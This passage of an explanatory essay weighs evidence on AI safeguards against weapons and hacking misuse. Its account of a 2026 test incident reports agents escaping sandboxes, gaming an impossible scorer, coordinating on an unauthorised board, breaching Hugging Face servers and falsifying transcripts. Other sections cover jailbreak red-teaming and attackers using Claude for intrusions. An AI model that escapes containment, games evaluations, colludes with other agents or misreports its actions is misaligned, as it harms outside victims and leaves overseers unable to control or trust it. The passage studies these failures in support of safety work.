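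Clymer and colleagues call the one-month repair time arbitrary. It leaves a margin of two months in their simulation, but only if the developer notices the jailbreak at once. If attackers shared it privately for ten weeks before the developer noticed, a repair a month later would come too late. A month would also be too long for any kind of harm that a jailbreak makes possible within days, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

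The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. This is probably optimistic, because news that a leading model will now explain how to make a weapon might encourage more people to try. The uplift model has six assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that some are false. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent, but attackers can share what they learn. It also assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time, so it holds D fixed, although an assistant that suggested a deadlier plan would increase D.

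The defence of these estimates is that a developer can choose each assumption so that any error overstates the risk. But Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious estimates would repeatedly raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

### The safety case around the model

The equations are one part of the paper's safety case, a longer argument that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a stated limit. To support this, the developer has to show that the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along the route the developer studied. The developer also has to show that its tests and the uplift model don't underestimate the risk over the coming month, that it would react within that month, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

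Much of the paper is about how to keep the red-team results from overstating how well the safeguard works. The red-teamers should be better at evasion than novices and have at least the same resources. They should earn more for breaking the safeguard and own no shares in the developer. Banning their accounts would waste their time, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time a real attacker would lose to each ban. A second team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

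There is much less evidence that the test requests are representative, or that the model's assumptions and numerical inputs are cautious. For these claims, the example safety case cites only expert assessment. It describes the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right as long as the developer shows how much the result changes when the guesses change.

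### How much the model adds in the first place

A safeguard can't prevent more harm than the model would add without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure what AI adds with an uplift ratio, U, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They complain that red-team reports rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools.

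If a model multiplies the number of successful attacks by U, a perfect safeguard can reduce the total by a fraction of at most 1 − 1/U. In the invented example, U is 40, so a perfect safeguard would prevent 97.5% of successful attacks. If U were 1.4, it could prevent less than a third.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory test of uplift so far. Models already did well on written virology questions, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work, as one of the trial's authors explained in a post for the research organisation METR (2026).

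In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants anything about the tasks.

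Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

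With so few successes, the trial had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless. It does count against a very large effect, since the intervals for the core tasks and the pooled estimate both have upper limits of 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should be able to detect, and an effect that large looks unlikely for these models and novices.

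The AI group also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group got through. The models explained procedures well but often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the idea that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

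A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and equipment, which the trial supplied, but might have more than eight weeks, some training in biology, or a better model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Larger effects on paper

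AI makes a bigger difference when the task is to write or calculate something. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate with AI would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

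*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts this figure with the weak result in the laboratory. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, adds that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests.

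The evidence from whole attack plans is more mixed. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with a model from the start. Others planned with only the internet, and part of that group revised their plans with the model the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

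A trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, the result wasn't statistically significant and one participant was a significant outlier. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. This conclusion is too strong, because a comparison between two models can't rule out that both might help a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test in such cases, to check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

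The trials seem to disagree mainly because they measure different parts of the work. An attack requires a good protocol, but the laboratory results suggest that most novices would fail to carry out even a good one. If so, p_pre is much closer to p_none for a complete attack than scores on written tasks suggest, and safeguards on 2025 models may have had little novice uplift to remove. That could change quickly if newer models give fewer wrong sequences or guide people better through practical work.

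### What experts' guesses are worth

The laboratory trial also tested the kind of expert judgement that the uplift model depends on. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's outcome.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
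|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew the most about virology overestimated what the unguarded model adds by the most, although the groups were small. An overestimate is cautious when a developer is estimating total risk, but not when a developer is claiming credit for a safeguard, because it also exaggerates how much harm the safeguard prevents.

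Estimating actual harm from laboratory skill is harder still. The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they learned the trial's results, their median fell slightly, to 0.2%.

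Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial had found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the other group. The median outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that much of the risk comes from people who don't need AI, or that other barriers would still stop most novices. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. A small increase in risk can justify an expensive safeguard when D is this large, if the estimates are even roughly right.

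### Anthropic's argument without a total

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is one of the most detailed arguments a developer has published for its own safeguards. It was released in redacted form in May 2025, when the company introduced its stricter protections. Anthropic declined to calculate the risk, writing that it "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The company instead set itself a qualitative standard, to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone build a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way of those routes.

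The reasoning is otherwise close to that of Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about a publicly known universal jailbreak that keeps working. It considers other routes less likely, including buying a jailbreak on the black market, abusing the exemptions it grants to trusted customers, and stealing the model's weights. The report admits that protection is weaker against an attacker who needs only a little help, since he might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone.

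Much of the argument depends on how quickly safeguards can be repaired. In one test, Anthropic generated variations on known jailbreaks, retrained its classifier on them and tried it on later attacks from the same red-teaming programme. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although releasing it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked more questions in some sets, with the rate rising from 17.9% to 21.5% in one of them.

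Anthropic expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on one day in five to ten, or less. If the same share of attackers in the invented example got the full benefit of an unguarded model, the safeguard would remove 81% of the uplift with jailbreaks available a tenth of the time and 72% with them available a fifth of the time, compared with 90% if there were none. The loss of protection would be smaller if attackers needed continuous help for months, and larger if they could save up their questions for a day when a jailbreak works. The report gives reasons for expecting such jailbreaks to be rare but no calculation behind the figure.

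Red-team hours are even harder to put into the model. Anthropic reports that the four people who got through all eight questions in its public contest each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. At 40 hours a week, 50 hours is a delay of little more than a week, which would remove only about 14% of the uplift if attackers give up after two months on average, as in the example. But dividing all the contest's hours by its four successes gives about 925 hours per success, or more than five months of full-time work, which would remove about 95%.

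Neither figure is right for a novice. The first leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and the second is calculated as if each attacker were an average contestant who keeps going until he succeeds. A developer could use the same contest to argue that a safeguard is poor or that it is excellent, so it would have to choose its method before seeing the results.

Anthropic also ran a small experiment that comes closer to measuring effectiveness directly. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded AI assistant, and eight had a guarded assistant and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. The groups correspond to the three situations in the model (no assistant, an unguarded one and a guarded one), except that the last group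 didn't have to find the jailbreak themselves.

The people with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than either of the other groups. Those with the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet, even though Anthropic had given them an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently made the model's answers so much worse for this task that it gave the attacker little help. The uplift model would not capture this loss of quality if it counted requests only as answered or refused, so Clymer and colleagues grade each answer against the unguarded model's.

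The trial had eight people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate advantage, and it tested only a written plan. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of other systems produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a model without safeguards, so the same trial using one of those jailbreaks might have had a very different result.

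## Near misses and minor incidents

Most inputs to a risk model are guesses about events that nobody has seen happen. A near miss has happened, so investigators can work out which safeguards failed, which held, and how close the event came to disaster. Because nobody planned it, a near miss can also expose a weakness that no tester thought of.

The same event can look like a success or a warning. If a burglar gets through four locked doors and gives up at the fifth, the owner can say that the security worked or that it nearly failed. Which is closer to the truth depends on how likely the fifth door was to hold. Nuclear engineers have a way of estimating this kind of probability.

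### Accident precursor analysis

In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to analyse near misses at reactors. Its analysts look for accident precursors, events that could have been part of a chain leading to damage to a reactor's core. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how they used event trees, diagrams that follow a fault through each barrier that could stop it.

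To assess a precursor, analysts treat everything that failed in the real event as certain to fail. They give every other barrier its usual probability of failure, even if it held, because it could have failed. The event's conditional core damage probability is the chance that all the remaining barriers would have failed too.

Suppose that a storm cuts a reactor off from the electrical grid while one of its two emergency generators is out for maintenance. The other generator starts, and nothing else goes wrong. If that generator fails to start 5% of the time, and the crew fails to restore power in time in 10% of such cases (both figures are invented), the conditional probability of core damage is

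1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or one in 200. With both generators available it would have been 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 4,000, so the maintenance made the storm twenty times as dangerous. This assumes that the generators fail independently, which two machines of the same design may not do.

In 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm at the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina, and one emergency generator couldn't supply its part of the plant until operators closed a breaker almost two and a half hours later. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the probability of core damage, given this event, at one in 500.

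The method also works when nothing visible has happened. Imagine that the generator had been broken for three months without anyone noticing, and that the grid never failed in that time. If the grid fails once in thirty years, the chance of a failure in those three months was about 0.0083. The added risk of core damage is

0.0083 × (0.005 − 0.00025) ≈ 0.00004

or one in 25,000. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In a staff paper, the NRC (1999) gave its goal as no more than one significant precursor a year.

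Few reported events at nuclear reactors turn out to be accident precursors. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from American reactors in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24, and found that nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

The results depend on how accurately the model represents the plant. According to Sattison, the earliest models distinguished between plants only very crudely. In 1990 the programme's analysts identified 28 precursors, but also 53 potentially significant events that they couldn't practically analyse or had too little information about. They could at least specify what they were trying to prevent and which barriers were there to prevent it, whereas most AI disasters have no agreed list of either.

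### Do small accidents predict large ones?

A simpler approach would be to count minor events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. These figures, drawn as a triangle with the harmless accidents at the bottom, persuaded many safety managers that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. If this held for AI, developers could infer the risk of a catastrophe from the number of small failures in their safeguards.

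Minor and major accidents often have different causes. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The panel that later reviewed safety at BP's American refineries found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Those rates reflected accidents such as slips and falls, so they were a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

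A count of events can be badly misleading even when every event has passed the same test of seriousness. Hunter reports 74 nuclear precursors for 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carries about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. Halving the number of the other 72 would have reduced the total risk by only about 18%.

Incident counts and risk can even move in opposite directions. Sattison gives 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 and 58 for the following two years, or about 15 a year and then 29. He calls the yearly numbers approximately the same, which may be true per reactor, since more reactors were running by 1980. Over the same two periods, the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and precursors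 in which failures were less closely linked.

Heinrich's idea is more plausible when the small event is a step toward the large one. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of its sandbox has done something that a far more destructive agent would also have to do. But a thousand complaints about chatbots insulting customers would be almost no evidence about the risk of a biological attack, because insulting a customer isn't a step toward one.

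### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented near miss so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to exploit flaws in a piece of software. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report.

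In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

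Because of a mistake in the test, the agents that used the board had usually received impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

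OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date (2026) | What came to OpenAI's attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Those who later led the incident response didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a message board and suspicious network activity | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
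| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to the intrusion on 20 July |

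Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible nine days after the intrusion began and about eight weeks after the sighting in late May. The alert on 19 July also concerned separate activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

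Three safeguards failed. The sandboxes didn't contain the agents, the company's monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests, and the staff who saw early signs didn't get the tests stopped permanently. Repairs made in early July held only until July 8, when agents found another way out.

The harm stayed limited partly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and replaced stolen credentials, and because some systems refused the agents' requests for wider access. It also mattered that the agents wanted a good test score. Some of them recognised that the attack was wrong and declined to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Many runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. A safety engineer would be reluctant to count the agents' goals, their choices or the end of these runs as barriers, because nobody designed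 them to stop an attack and nobody knows if they would work again.

This makes it very hard to estimate the intrusion's conditional probability of catastrophe, as the NRC does for reactor incidents. If agents with this much access turned to something destructive one time in a hundred, and one such attempt in a hundred ended in catastrophe, the probability would be one in 10,000. If both guesses were one in a thousand, it would be one in a million, which just meets the NRC's threshold for a precursor. We have no data to tell us which estimate is closer.

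### What the intrusion says about safeguards

Because so many protections were off, the incident is better evidence about H₀, the expected harm without safeguards, than about H₁, the expected harm with them. It was close to an experiment that nobody would run on purpose, in which capable models act on real systems without their usual restrictions. After July, it is hard to argue that such models would do no serious damage through their own actions, so the safeguards against those actions have something to prevent.

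OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how often models compromise the systems around them while working on ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If harm fell by the same factor, those measures would be at least 99% effective. But a hundredfold drop would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent set up the message board that the others joined. Harm could fall by much more than the rate if the agents never found each other, or by much less if a few persistent agents were enough to cause it.

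OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after the incident, specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so catching the same incident again is an easy test. An alert also isn't enough by itself, as the one on 27 June shows. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the failure in June more directly than a better monitor would.

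These claims come from OpenAI, which brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues didn't check them. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, notes that it did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the extent of the compromise. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the terms and could remove non-public information from their report.

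The investigators' data also had gaps. The LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives* notes that the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and that the investigators estimated they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. In 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, although the investigators saw only small and obvious cases. The investigators needed AI to read so much text. Commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post about the report, objected that the investigators had relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

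None of this casts much doubt on the main events, which left traces at two companies. But it means the public knows far more about what the agents did than about why the safeguards failed to stop them.

### Other agents, and misuse that developers stopped

The intrusion was one of several incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of which took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Isolation had failed in those tests too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Agents also reached US government systems, including a Medicare portal. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours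 after disclosing that its agents had probed government sites.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, a rate of roughly one action for every six runs. The rate applies only to the tasks and models in that test, but readers could not calculate any rate from a list of incidents without the number of runs.

Developers' threat reports describe another kind of near miss, in which somebody misuses a model and the developer steps in. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude carried out most of the work, so its refusal training had failed. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Claude also hindered the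 attackers by sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

This was more than a near miss for the organisations that the group broke into. The case counts against Claude's refusals and in favour of Anthropic's monitoring. It doesn't show how reliable the monitoring is, because Anthropic could have published the same account whether it catches 90% of such campaigns or 1%.

Nearly all these cases involve hacking or agents escaping from a test. Computer intrusions leave logs, and the victims have their own reasons to check them, as Hugging Face did. When someone gets help with a pathogen, the conversation may look like ordinary research, and any laboratory work happens where the developer can't see it. Anthropic's five biological cases from September 2026 are the nearest equivalent, but the users' intent was unclear. The July intrusion therefore provides very little evidence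 about the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, especially since the classifiers OpenAI had turned off for the test were for hacking.

### What a rising count means

News of more incidents may reflect worse safety, but it may also reflect better monitoring or more openness:

reported incidents = incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year, and developers detect 10% of them and disclose half of those they detect. The public hears of five. The next year 50 incidents happen, but developers detect 60% of them and disclose 80% of those they detect, so the public hears of 24. Reports increase almost fivefold even though the number of incidents halves.

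Incident counts can also change because the definition of an incident changes. Sattison reports that the NRC's programme found 63 precursors in 1987 but included only 33 in the main body of its report, because it had just introduced the threshold of one in a million. Three years earlier, a new rule had required a detailed report on every event in which a reactor shut down suddenly. The totals across those years therefore reflect changes in the rules as well as how the reactors performed. For this reason, Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to infer overall risk trends.

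The nuclear industry has an unusually complete record because the law requires plants to report. The NRC also keeps permanent inspectors at each plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Late reports still occur in the NRC's wider work. The agency's fiscal year 2025 report included a fiscal year 2023 event at a Kansas City hospital that NRC staff had overlooked until July 2025.

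AI companies have more freedom to decide what the public hears. People outside OpenAI learned of the warning signs from May and June only after the July intrusion became public. Developers that investigate thoroughly and publish the results can also look worse than those that do neither. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

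Such a log would be more useful if two groups looked for incidents separately. For example, if automated monitoring finds 30 incidents and a manual review finds 20, with 10 on both lists, then monitoring has found half of the incidents the reviewers found. If the two methods are independent, monitoring has probably found about half of all incidents, so the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 40, which leaves about 20 undetected. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. For AI incidents the estimate would probably be too low, because an agent that hides its actions well enough to escape one method is more likely to escape the other.

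Counting both attempts and blocks would let analysts calculate how often safeguards fail. Suppose agents try to leave their sandboxes 1,000 times in a year. The sandbox stops 980 attempts, staff stop another 15 after an alert, and five agents reach an outside system. The sandbox fails in 2% of attempts, and the alerts fail in 25% of the attempts that get past the sandbox, so 0.5% of attempts get through both. If five agents get out again the following year, but in 5,000 attempts, the combined failure rate falls to 0.1%. The number of escapes alone would not show this improvement. Analysts could also use the separate rates in an event tree, at least up to the point where an agent gets out.

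If several copies of one agent try the same trick, a developer would have to count that as one attempt. It would also have to report how often the monitoring raises false alarms, because staff who get many may stop taking alerts seriously.

Detection times matter most for safeguards that rely on people stepping in. In July, about three days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the first intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI needed twelve days to begin containing them. An alert within an hour and a pause 30 minutes later would have come well before the intrusion, but an alert after four days would have been too late to prevent it, however quickly staff responded. Outsiders would need the full range of detection times to judge such a safeguard, because an average of one day could include a few cases that took weeks.

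## How other sectors judge protection against rare disasters

Regulators in other fields have also had to judge protection against disasters that hadn't happened yet, and some have had decades to find out whether they were right. Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Inspectors stage attacks on power plants and airports to test their security. Drug regulators approve some treatments that nobody can ethically test on patients.

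### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

By 1975, American reactors of the types then in commercial use had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a fuel melt. By the rule of three, that record rules out only melt rates above 1.5% per reactor per year. At that rate, the 100 reactors expected by about 1980 would have averaged three meltdowns every two years, so the record was of little use to anyone deciding whether to build them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) calculated the risk instead. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years.

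The method starts with event trees, diagrams that analysts now also use to study near misses, and adds a fault tree for each safety system in them. A fault tree traces the system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers have data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail, so they can estimate how often a whole cooling system would fail even if none ever has.

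Suppose that an emergency cooling system fails if both its pumps fail or if a valve they share sticks. Each pump fails once in 100 starts and the valve sticks once in 10,000 (these figures are invented). If the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails when needed is about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the system fails to handle a burst once in five million years. Nobody could observe such a rate directly, but a few hundred test starts would give a fair estimate of how often a pump fails. The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the system fails about six times as often.

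Rasmussen's team traced thousands of possible accidents in this way and put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 300 times lower than the operating record alone could support. They acknowledged that nobody could prove they had found every important path to a meltdown, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

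Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them, as Thomas Wellock recounts in the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*. The panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". According to an NRC summary, the panel couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error margins were generally much too narrow. Lewis said the same on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, defended the central estimate but agreed that the error margins were too narrow. It concluded that if the study had understated the risk, it was by a factor of less than four, and that it had more likely overstated the risk by a factor of twelve.

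The NRC disowned the study's executive summary. Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study had been useful for finding weaknesses even though nobody could say whether its estimate of the total risk was right.

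There have been more accidents since. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts three that damaged a reactor's core (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. Calculated rates of core damage for individual water-cooled plants were mostly between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The table uses three accidents and 15,000 reactor-years, the figures most favourable to the calculations, and assumes that accidents are independent.

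| Calculated rate of core damage per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is compatible with the highest of these rates and almost rules out the lowest. The result depends heavily on which estimate is tested, which may explain why researchers describe the same few accidents so differently. Sornette and colleagues find the discrepancy between the record and the estimates worrying but warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) finds that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level, given some simplifying assumptions.

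The comparison also depends on which reactors one counts. The worldwide figures include designs that the Reactor Safety Study never examined, such as Chernobyl's. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect 0.25 core melts in that time, and the chance of at least one would be more than a fifth, so the American record doesn't refute the study.

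The calculations can also leave out whole classes of accident. Sornette and colleagues point out that the usual method examines one reactor at a time, in an otherwise orderly environment, and counts human errors only if they are unintentional. At Fukushima, a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors. In a later study, the NRC lists types of failure that engineers had recognised less well in 1975, and advises caution about any calculated rate below one in 100,000. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2021) study the NRC's approval of a newer reactor, the AP1000, and argue that claims about catastrophic accidents rest on different foundations from most engineering knowledge.

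Damage is even harder to predict than frequency. Sornette and colleagues examined 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Events at least ten times as costly were about a fifth as common, so each tenfold step up in cost contributed about twice as much expected damage as the step below. After Chernobyl the rate of events fell by roughly 70%, but each event was about as likely as before to become very costly. If harm from AI follows a similar pattern, most of the expected harm comes from events larger than any in the record, and a developer who used past incidents to estimate D, the damage per successful attack in the uplift model, would set it far too low.

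An AI developer could draw a fault tree for its classifiers, account bans and monitoring, and might find that two of them depend on the same weak component. Estimating how often each safeguard fails is much harder, because the rate can change quickly. Unlike a pump, which fails about as often at one plant as at another, a classifier that misses one attack in 100 today may miss nearly all of them next week if someone finds and shares a jailbreak.

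### Staged attacks on power plants and airports

An attacker looks for the weakest point, so the failure rate of locks and cameras is weak evidence of whether guards will stop him. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock assaults on nuclear plants since 1991 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The mock attackers have the weapons and tactics of the "design basis threat", the attack that the NRC requires every plant to be able to withstand.

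The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors walked the site, studied its defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios that targeted possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force tried to reach enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown or damage the spent fuel, and guards with simulated weapons tried to stop it. Other guards provided the plant's actual security during the exercise.

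Guards performed effectively in 30 of that year's 33 exercises, two of which took place at a fuel facility. One exercise was marginal, because the attackers destroyed some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy. The other two were ineffective. Two failures in 33 is a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 20%. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year.

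Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 mock attackers had reached their goal at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested (47%), although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, a prominent critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after September 2001 and has since relaxed some requirements. But the drop is large, and repeated testing probably contributed to it.

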